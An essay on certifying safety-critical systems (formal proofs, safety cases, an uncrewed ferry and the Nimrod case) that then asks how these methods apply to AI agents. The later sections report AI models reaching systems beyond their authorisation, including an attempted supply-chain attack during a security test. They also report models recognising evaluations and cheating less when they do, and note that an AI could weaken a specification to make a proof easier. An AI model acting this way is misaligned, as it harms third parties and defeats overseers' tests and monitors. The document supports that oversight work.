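AI can also write the verification tools themselves. A team from Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write a neural network verifier called vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. A tool written by AI needs more scrutiny than a proof written by AI, because if the tool wrongly reports that a property holds and provides no certificate, there is no proof to check. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false claim of proof can go unnoticed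 unless another tool finds a counterexample.

Making proofs easier to produce does not solve the problem of what to prove. A checker compares a proof with the written specification but does not test whether the specification describes what people need. If the spoiler requirement itself had lacked its brackets, an AI system could have produced a valid proof that the dangerous program was correct.

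An AI system that is allowed to edit the specification could make the proof easier by adding assumptions. If it assumed that intruding aircraft never turn, it might prove that an avoidance system always works, and every step of the proof would be valid. It could even add contradictory assumptions, such as that a distance is both above five kilometres and below three. Any property then holds, because no case satisfies the assumptions. Engineers therefore need to control the specification separately and review every change to it, including changes to definitions.

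AI could help review the requirements by suggesting missing cases or finding examples where two requirements conflict. People would still have to decide which behaviour is acceptable, as they did when 35 ACAS Xu networks failed a property that turned out to be too strict.

Image recognition is even harder, because to prove that a detector finds every aircraft, engineers would need a mathematical definition of all the images that contain one.

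## How proofs, tests and experience combine in a safety case

A safety case connects different pieces of evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The evidence has to be combined because a proof that a monitor's program is correct does not show whether the vehicle's sensors will detect a kayak, and a good test score for the sensors does not show what the vehicle will do next. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reports that independent assessors typically examine and challenge the argument as part of certification.

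### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines four terms that safety engineers use for the parts of a safety case. A claim states that something has a property, for example that a ferry can stop within 25 metres. Evidence consists of facts that bear directly on the claim, such as the results of 200 stopping tests. An argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim, which might be that the tests covered the heaviest load, the highest speed and the strongest current the ferry will meet. A defeater is a doubt or objection that could undermine any of these. For example, weed on the propeller could lengthen the stop, and the tests may all have taken place in clean water.

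Large claims rest on smaller ones, so a complete case looks like a tree. Assessors can start at the top and ask at each branch whether the smaller claims, if true, would make the larger one true.

### From British industry to transport

Safety cases grew out of British rules for dangerous industrial plants. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) describes nuclear licensing as the earliest example. A 1965 law requires nuclear plants to have a licence, and one of the licence's standard conditions is an adequate safety case. Britain began requiring chemical manufacturers to write safety reports after an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and a chemical accident at Seveso in Italy led to a European directive. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

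The operator writes the safety case because it creates the risk and knows the plant best. The regulator challenges the case and can forbid the operator to run the plant. Once the regulator accepts the case, running the plant in any way other than the case describes is an offence.

Several transport standards and regulations require a safety case. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) gives the rail standard EN 50129 and the car standard ISO 26262 as examples. In Britain, *RA 1205* requires a safety case for every aircraft on the military register, and Sujan and colleagues list similar defence rules for ships and land vehicles.

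The newest rules cover driverless road vehicles. A United Nations forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says manufacturers must document a safety case showing that the system can handle the whole driving task. The system must drive at least as well as a competent person, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

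Civil aircraft certification relies on a similar argument, but that argument is mostly unwritten, so Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct the one behind DO-178C. The MASS Code comes closer to a written argument because a shipowner has to link each requirement to the evidence that the ship meets it.

### A case for an uncrewed ferry

Consider a small electric ferry that crosses a harbour with nobody on board in control. Its main system uses a neural network to find other vessels in camera images and a planning program to steer around them. A separate monitor uses lidar and stops the ferry if anything comes too close.

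The company's top claim could be that, on its approved crossing, the ferry fails to avoid a collision in at most one of every 30,000 encounters that require it to act. If such an encounter happens once every 100 hours, that allows one collision in three million hours. The claim counts only collisions that happen while the ferry is still moving.

Five branches support the top claim.

| Branch | Claim | Main evidence | What a proof of the monitor contributes |
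|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | The ferry runs only in approved conditions, and other boats there stay below 4 metres per second | Traffic records, weather sensors, the harbour's speed limit | Nothing; it assumes the speed |
| Perception | The cameras and lidar detect vessels and swimmers early enough | Separate test images, staged encounters | Nothing; it assumes the lidar works |
| Decision logic | Given correct positions, the planner avoids others and follows the collision regulations | Simulation, trials on the water | Nothing |
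| Monitor | Given correct lidar data, the monitor stops the ferry in time | Formal proof, stopping tests | Direct support |
| Service experience | Real crossings match what the other branches assume | Supervised trials, incident reports | Nothing; experience may disprove its assumptions |

The company would struggle to prove the top claim through experience alone. A supervised trial of 5,000 hours would include only about 50 encounters that required the ferry to act. Even if the ferry handled all of them correctly, the company could use the zero-failure formula to claim a failure rate no better than one in 17. But the trial could give fairly good estimates of how often encounters happen, how fast other boats go and how often the monitor stops the ferry for no reason.

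Each branch should also record its defeaters, the objections that could undermine its argument. In the perception branch, an assessor might object that lidar gets a weak return from a low, black kayak. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three ways to deal with such an objection. The company could defeat it by testing the lidar with black kayaks. It could reduce the danger, perhaps by suspending the service when the rowing club is out. Or it could record the problem as a residual doubt, which the authority must knowingly accept if it approves the ferry. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that safety engineers have always questioned their own arguments but often leave these doubts implicit. Writing the doubts down lets someone else check how they were answered.

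### Where the proof fits

The proof supports one claim in the monitor branch, which is that the ferry will have stopped before any object the lidar reports can reach it. Suppose the ferry travels at up to 3 metres per second, takes up to one second to respond, and then slows by at least 0.25 metres per second every second. Before it stops, it covers at most

3 × 1 + 3² ÷ (2 × 0.25) = 21 metres.

This takes 13 seconds, during which a boat coming towards it at 4 metres per second covers 52 metres. The monitor must therefore act while the boat is still at least 73 metres away, and the engineers set it to act at 80. A theorem prover can show that 80 metres is enough for every combination of speeds and positions within the stated limits.

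Each assumption in the proof must appear as a claim elsewhere in the case. The domain branch must show that boats stay below 4 metres per second. A speedboat travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 130 metres while the ferry stopped, so the monitor would have to act at 151 metres. The perception branch must show that the lidar reports every object within 80 metres. Stopping tests must confirm the braking figure with a full load of passengers.

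The proof also does not show whether stopping is the right response. A ferry that stops in front of a large ship satisfies the proved property, but the ship may be unable to avoid the ferry. The company needs traffic data and an agreement with the harbour authority to address this risk.

### When one channel may be perfect

Multiplying the failure rates of the ferry's two collision-avoidance systems would be a mistake, because a difficult encounter could make both fail, just as difficult inputs made many of Knight and Leveson's separately written programs fail. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a situation in which a different multiplication is valid.

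The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it had no faults. Assessors instead required it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. A hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor, and it was simple enough that it might have no design faults.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. As in Rushby's analysis of DO-178C, a perfect channel is one that would never fail dangerously. Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the chance that B is imperfect. The whole system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

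P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The probability that A fails on a demand can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, because a difficult demand makes A more likely to fail but doesn't change whether B contains a fault. The product is a cautious bound on the probability that both channels fail, since it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

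In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and the same doubt can affect both estimates. If A fails in testing because its engineers misunderstood the task, assessors may suspect that B's engineers did too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for causes common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which matches a limit in British nuclear guidance on common-cause faults. With 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B, the result is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. Cutting the chance that B is imperfect from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ would only roughly halve the total, because C would still add 10⁻⁵.

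The least certain number is p_B. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for simple, thoroughly analysed software, but acknowledge that assessors have no experience in estimating it. If even one test of the finished channel reveals a dangerous fault, B is certainly imperfect, and the engineers have to replace it and start the argument again.

### What the proof changes in the ferry's numbers

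For the ferry, A is the main system and B is the monitor's program. Suppose the main system fails in one of every 1,000 encounters. Completing 3,000 representative staged encounters without a failure would support a rate no higher than this with 95% confidence. When the main system does fail, the monitor might not help because the lidar misses the object, the program does not meet its specification, or the specification is wrong.

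The lidar has a failure rate, as channel A does, because a sensor works better in some encounters than in others. Littlewood and Rushby would therefore not count its misses as imperfection, so the table lists it separately. The percentages are invented for illustration.

| Cause of collision | Without a proof | With a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Something disables both systems | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
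| Main system fails and lidar misses the object (1%) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Main system fails and monitor's program is faulty (2%, or 0.1% with a proof) | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Main system fails and monitor's specification is wrong (0.4%) | 0.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 23,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 40,000 |

The proof removes 95% of the risk from a faulty monitor program but only 43% of the total risk. This brings the ferry within its limit of one in 30,000. Further work on the program would barely reduce the total risk, so the company would do better to spend its money on the lidar.

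The lidar's 1% miss rate also has to hold for the objects that the main system fails to avoid, which are probably harder to detect than the average boat. If the lidar missed 5% of them, the total would rise to 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, about twice the limit, even though the proof would still be valid.

A monitor can also meet its specification exactly and still make things worse. In May 1997 an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 stalled several times. One of its monitors treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. A proof that the monitor met its specification would have succeeded.

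Littlewood and Rushby recommend choosing what to monitor from the claims in the safety case. They cite an Airbus A340 that lost power from two engines in 2005 because the tanks feeding them ran dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer checked for low fuel, but the aircraft's warning system used its output only if both fuel-control computers had failed. A safety case would presumably have included the claim that fuel stays properly distributed among the tanks. A monitor for that claim could have warned the crew much earlier in the flight.

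### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the safety case "riddled with errors" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025).

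Haddon-Cave (2017) later described how this happened in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The military had outsourced the whole safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The people who flew and maintained Nimrods had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The case left 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel could meet hot pipes.

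Railways had similar problems. Haddon-Cave cites evidence given to the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. One witness said auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Another called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective".

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the military keep them but write them in-house, make them much shorter and give front-line staff a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would show how they control the risks instead of assuming the aircraft is safe. Britain's Military Aviation Authority kept the name, and its manual, *MASSC*, warns authors about the faults in the Nimrod case.

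### Confirmation bias and flawed arguments

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the most prominent academic critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she questions their use as a basis for certification, mainly because of confirmation bias. An engineer asked to show that a ferry is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and read doubtful results favourably, and so may miss evidence that someone looking for ways to sink it might find. Hobbs cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Researchers who work on safety cases, such as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, also accept the criticism as credible.

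The arguments themselves can also be faulty. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, draws partly on a survey of real safety arguments. A typical fallacy is to conclude that a hazard does not exist because no evidence of it has been found. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, describes safety cases that claim every identified hazard has been acceptably mitigated, but refer the reader to a hazard log that shows a more complicated position. Haddon-Cave has seen diagrams that were yards long, and Kelly warns that elaborate diagrams can make a weak argument look convincing.

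Leveson's paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* also says that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson's review of the paper calls this a "bold statement". Even if it is true, it is weak evidence against safety cases, because governments tend to demand them where the work is already dangerous.

### Assurance 2.0 and the newer standards

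*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, addresses confirmation bias by requiring safety case authors to search systematically for defeaters and record how they dealt with each. It also asks for deductive arguments wherever possible, so that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. If the ferry's case claims only that the cameras detect vessels and that the planner avoids whatever they detect, those claims do not guarantee that the ferry avoids swimmers.

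The team writing a safety case must also measure how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim. One way is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose assessors think there is a 50% chance that the ferry's detector is good enough. A good detector passes 99% of tests with large white motorboats, but a bad one that overlooks kayaks passes 98% of them, so a pass raises the assessors' confidence only to about 50.3%. If a good detector also passes 99% of tests with kayaks in low sun, but the bad one passes just 5%, passing one of those raises it to 95%. This calculation would show how little a biased team adds to a safety case by filling it with motorboat tests.

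The method still relies on judgement. A team can list only the defeaters it thinks of, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for how much evidence is enough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a way to characterise and manage defeaters.

AMLAS (2021), the University of York's guidance on safety cases for machine learning, divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It provides a template for the argument at each stage. For the ferry's neural network, the team would turn "avoid collisions" into a measurable requirement, such as detecting a kayak at 100 metres in rain. They would then argue that the data contain enough kayaks in rain, that training used the data properly and that the result holds on the ferry's own computer. This makes it harder to present a high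 test score without explaining how it relates to safety.

York's companion guidance, SACE (2022), covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings, including what it does outside its operational design domain, for example in sudden fog. The templates in both documents help inexperienced authors, but a team could also fill them in mechanically.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but does not set an acceptable level of risk. Its long lists of hazards and other topics to consider make it harder to overlook one. It also links claims to measurements taken in service. For example, the ferry's operator might count boats travelling faster than 4 metres per second. If the count rises above an agreed limit, the team has to revise the case, even if nothing has gone wrong. This is a good answer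 to the complaint that safety cases are ignored after approval, provided someone has the authority to stop the ferry.

### Do safety cases improve decisions?

The clearest evidence in favour of safety cases comes from individual examples. Wilkinson describes an offshore operator that, while preparing its case, noticed long stretches of pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on changes. Another operator moved its crew's living quarters to a separate platform at the end of a 70-metre bridge when safety case rules were on the way. Wilkinson thinks preparing the case brings more benefit than the finished document does. That would explain why outsourcing the Nimrod's case did so much damage, since it left the people who operated the aircraft out of the preparation.

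These examples cannot show how often safety cases help, or whether another kind of review would have found the same problems more cheaply. Sujan and colleagues called in 2016 for more research on the effectiveness and cost of safety cases. Habli and colleagues raised the question again in 2020, and noted that many people doubt whether safety cases are worth their substantial cost.

To answer part of the question, researchers could plant a serious flaw in a ferry's design and give two groups of assessors the same evidence, presented to one group as a safety case that lists defeaters and to the other as a conventional set of test reports. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second found the flaw, about 80 assessors in each group would normally be enough to detect the difference. This would test how well a safety case helps its readers, but not how much its authors learn by writing it.

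The UN rules of 2026 show that governments are willing to rely on safety cases, but they are not evidence that safety cases lead to better decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said the rules depend more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers will have to report how their vehicles perform on the road, so regulators should eventually be able to compare that performance with the claims they accepted.

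## Which certification methods could carry over to AI agents

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. The argument for certifying agents as authorities certify aircraft is that agents can do serious harm, their makers gain by releasing them quickly, and customers have no practical way to judge their safety. Air passengers are in much the same position, and governments protect them by requiring a formal finding of safety before an aircraft enters service. On this argument, an agent that controls money, computers or machinery should need one too.

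This conclusion follows only if the methods used to reach such a finding also work for agents. In transport, those methods rely on six premises: the authority can limit the conditions of use, the approved version stays fixed, engineers can rate the severity of possible harm in advance and specify what the software must do, tests predict how it will behave in use, and an independent assessor sees the evidence. None of these premises holds perfectly, even for vehicles.

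### Keeping an agent within its domain

Fences and platform doors help to keep a driverless metro within its operational design domain. The closest equivalent for an agent is a sandbox, a computing environment that restricts what the agent can reach. A sandbox can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

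Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, whereas a metro operator would expect to learn within seconds that a train had passed the end of its permitted track.

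EASA's 2026 concept paper covers large language models, the kind of model behind most agents, and cautiously allows off-the-shelf ones under strict limits on how critical their function may be. According to mefby, the paper places artificial general intelligence "outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified", but this term refers to a hypothetical machine that can do almost anything. Since nobody can trace a large language model's outputs to requirements, EASA accepts the declared domain as a partial substitute. An agent confined to one task might fit this approach. The same model with free use of a computer and the internet probably would not, because its developer would have no meaningful domain to declare.

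### Approving a fixed version

A developer can freeze a model by leaving its weights unchanged, so the main difficulty is how quickly new models replace old ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, published it 113 days later, on 5 November. Within a week, outside testers were reporting on a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

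Freezing the weights also constrains an agent less than it would an aircraft's software, because an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools, its notes from earlier tasks and the text it reads. A hostile email can work like an instruction. Nobody can check every web page an agent might open in the way that railway engineers can check the data describing a line. An authority could instead approve the limits around the agent and let the company replace the model inside them, as ASTM intends with run-time assurance.

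### Grading the harm

Grading an agent by its task would be a mistake, because the agent can cause harm outside that task, as a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Judged by the task, the worst outcome was a failed exercise, but in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In one run, it tried to plant malicious code in software that other people use, which is known as a supply-chain attack. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to models for general release.

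The harm an AI agent can do depends on what it can access, so an authority would have to grade everything the agent's tools allow it to do. Open internet access could put almost any capable agent in the highest risk class. The authority could then restrict the agent's operation until the worst case is tolerable, as drone regulators do.

Restrictions of this kind do not help grade a whole model, because its developer cannot foresee every use. Anthropic sets thresholds for particular dangers, including automating AI research. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from this danger, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen extensive non-public data, so the disagreement was not simply due to a lack of inside information.

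### Writing down the requirements

The instructions for a general-purpose agent resemble the rule on good seamanship more than the logic for an aircraft's spoilers. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its models should behave. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a passage from it that asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. People can read and debate this requirement, but a tester still has to decide which differences in behaviour would violate it.

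Clearer requirements would solve only part of the problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies. Wrong requirements are the main danger in flight software, but an agent can also violate a correct requirement it can state.

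### Tests that an agent can recognise

The zero-failure formula is valid only if the tests resemble actual use. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had broken this condition by programming diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

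In the worst case, the model behaves well whenever it considers this possibility, so only the other 4% of tests provide evidence about ordinary use. If 3,000 tests produced no failures, only 120 of them would count, and they would support a failure rate of one in 40 instead of one in 1,000.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, so researchers need to measure separately whether the suspicion changes its behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task on which it sometimes cheats. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the result tentative because the experiment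 took only a couple of days and the chart covers one task. Still, an authority that had found that this cue had little effect on Fable 5.1 could not safely assume the same for Fable 5.2.

Researchers could run the same tasks with and without signs of a test. About 35 runs of each kind would normally be enough to detect a gap as large as that between 34% and 7%, but detecting a gap between 2% and 1% would take about 2,300 of each. Researchers would also have to make the runs without those signs realistic enough that the model did not suspect a test. According to cheema, in Anthropic's own audits, awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. Anthropic published little or nothing about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

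Observing agents in real use reduces the problem. Developers commonly have a second AI system review an agent's actions and written reasoning. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team expected. Monitoring a fighter for ground collisions is easier because the monitor does not need to interpret the pilot's reasoning.

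### Evaluators inside the company

An outside body can publicly disagree with an AI developer. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

In October 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That reason will weaken as models become more capable. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal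 report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced better terms for future reviews. A METR team gets access similar to an employee's and publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the assessments. It says these "embedded evaluators" should have relevant expertise and hold no equity in the company.

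According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the evidence might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

In aviation too, the public normally sees little of a manufacturer's certification data, but the FAA can see the data and refuse a certificate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges says an accountant with similar ties would have to decline an audit.

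The lack of authority is the more serious problem. METR may know a great deal about a dangerous model and still be unable to stop its release. The manufacturers' engineers who check aircraft for the FAA act for a regulator that can keep an aircraft on the ground, although the FAA knew too little about MCAS to use that power well with the 737 MAX.

### Safety cases for AI models

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make that an advanced model is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls around it would prevent one, it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposes that developers use safety cases in their own decisions and that governments use them in regulation. METR's verdict in October relied mostly on the first kind of argument,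 which fails once a model becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic has tried something similar. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, hidden tendency to act against their developers' intentions across many situations.

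Four smaller claims support this one, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

Different kinds of evidence can fail together, as when fog blinds two obstacle detectors at once. If one in 20 badly misaligned models recognises every test and behaves well throughout, any combination of tests will miss at least 5% of these models. Anthropic lists test awareness among the report's limitations, but an assessor would also want an estimate of how much it weakens several of the claims at once, like the common-cause term in Littlewood and Rushby's formula.

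### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes replacing much of this judgement with proof. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification. The ACAS X proof had the same parts: equations of motion, a minimum separation between aircraft, and a theorem prover.

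Critics such as Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubt that anyone can model the physical world in enough detail to prove useful results about the most serious dangers. The ACAS X proof was laborious even though it dealt with only two aircraft and a few quantities. An equivalent proof for an agent that sends emails would need a model of how people respond to the emails.

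For now, proof is more useful for the limits around an agent than for the agent itself. Proofs about the agent would need world models that predict human responses, and no established theory does that as reliably as the laws of motion predict an aircraft's path. Supporters can reply that AI could help write the models as well as the proofs, but people would still need some way to check the models.

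### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a wholesaler wants an agent to read and pay about 80 invoices a day, averaging $500 each. EASA suggests that authorities begin by asking what an AI system is for, what its limits are and what people should not use it for. The wholesaler could declare a domain in which the agent may pay up to $10,000 per invoice and $50,000 per day, only to suppliers on an approved list and only for orders a person has placed. The agent can read the list and the orders but cannot change them. Staff handle everything else and check the bank account every morning.

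The company could then borrow aviation's severity classes.

| Class | Failure | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A correct invoice goes unpaid for a few days | A late fee |
| Major | A genuine supplier receives too much | $10,000, usually recoverable |
| Hazardous | Money goes to a fraudster | $50,000 before the morning check |
| Catastrophic | The agent breaks into other systems, inside or outside the company | No clear limit |

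Run-time assurance could carry over to an AI agent that pays suppliers. The agent sends payment requests to a monitor, a short conventional program that holds the only credentials for the bank account. The monitor checks the supplier, account number, order and limits before it pays. If a check fails, it refuses the payment and alerts the staff. This fallback is easy because a late payment does little harm.

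Engineers can prove that the monitor never pays out more than $50,000 in a day. Let T be the total paid so far that day and x the amount requested. The monitor pays only if

x > 0 and T + x ≤ 50,000,

and then adds x to T. The total starts at zero, and every accepted payment leaves it at or below 50,000. It therefore stays within the limit whatever the agent requests, even if someone replaces the model.

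Without the condition x > 0, a request for −$30,000 could reduce the recorded total and make room for another $30,000 of real payments. The monitor must also finish one request before it starts the next. If T is $45,000 and the monitor checks two $5,000 requests at the same time, it could approve both and bring total payments to $55,000. The proof also assumes that the agent has no other route to the bank.

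The company can estimate how often the agent makes mistakes within these limits by running it on 3,000 past invoices without letting it pay. If it makes no errors, the company can be 95% confident that it gets no more than about one in 1,000 wrong. At 20,000 invoices a year, that would mean up to 20 errors, costing about $10,000 if they were of average size. Many companies could accept this. Several claims would still lack good support:

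- **Live behaviour.** The agent might recognise old invoices as a test and take more care with them.
- **Fraud.** Past invoices reveal little about new tricks, because fraudsters change their methods when one stops working.
- **Records.** A fraudster could persuade an employee to change a supplier's account number, and the monitor would then approve the wrong account.
- **Other tools.** The agent might do harm through its email account, which the payment monitor does not control.

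A fraudster who found wording that fooled the agent could also use it against other companies. If 10,000 companies used the same model with the same limits, the fraudster could in principle take $500 million in a day while every monitor worked as its engineers had proved it would. An authority would need to consider that total as well as each company's loss.

Under EASA's approach to AI tools in aviation, a tool may not need qualification if someone independently verifies everything it produces. An accountant could likewise check every payment an AI agent makes, but this would remove much of the reason for using the agent. Without that check, an authority could still reasonably allow the agent to operate with low payment limits, provided the company also restricted the agent's use of email and other tools. Most of the supporting evidence would then concern the limits and the monitor rather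 than the model.

### Proposals for legislation

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for regulating the most advanced AI models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Three of them have rough counterparts in aviation.

| Amodei's principle | Closest counterpart in aviation |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | The manufacturer's safety assessment |
| Testing and auditing | The authority's tests and inspections |
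| Embedded evaluators | Engineers who check work on the authority's behalf |
| Speed limits on AI that improves AI | None |
| Pacing the development of advanced AI | None |

The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR's review of the July models appeared after 113 days, so a similar review would finish too late to inform that decision. Embedded evaluators could start earlier, which is a good practical reason to have them.

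Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, and argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this relies on careful operation to solve problems that may go much deeper. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made nearly the opposite complaint. He called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to control. That danger is real if large developers help to write requirements that only they can afford to meet. Aviation has the same problem because manufacturers' engineers help to write its standards, but few people would abandon those standards as a result.

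Critics also worry about what a federal law would replace. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico published in October, would have overridden some state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the draft was not clearly better than passing no bill. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from liability.

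The five principles mostly concern the companies that develop advanced models. Transport authorities also approve operators, and much of the danger from an agent depends on what its operator connects it to. A wholesaler could limit a model's payments to $50,000 or give the same model unrestricted access to the company's bank account.

Lawmakers would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. The Next Web reported that under Anthropic's October draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to convince the authority that its design is safe before the aircraft can enter service.
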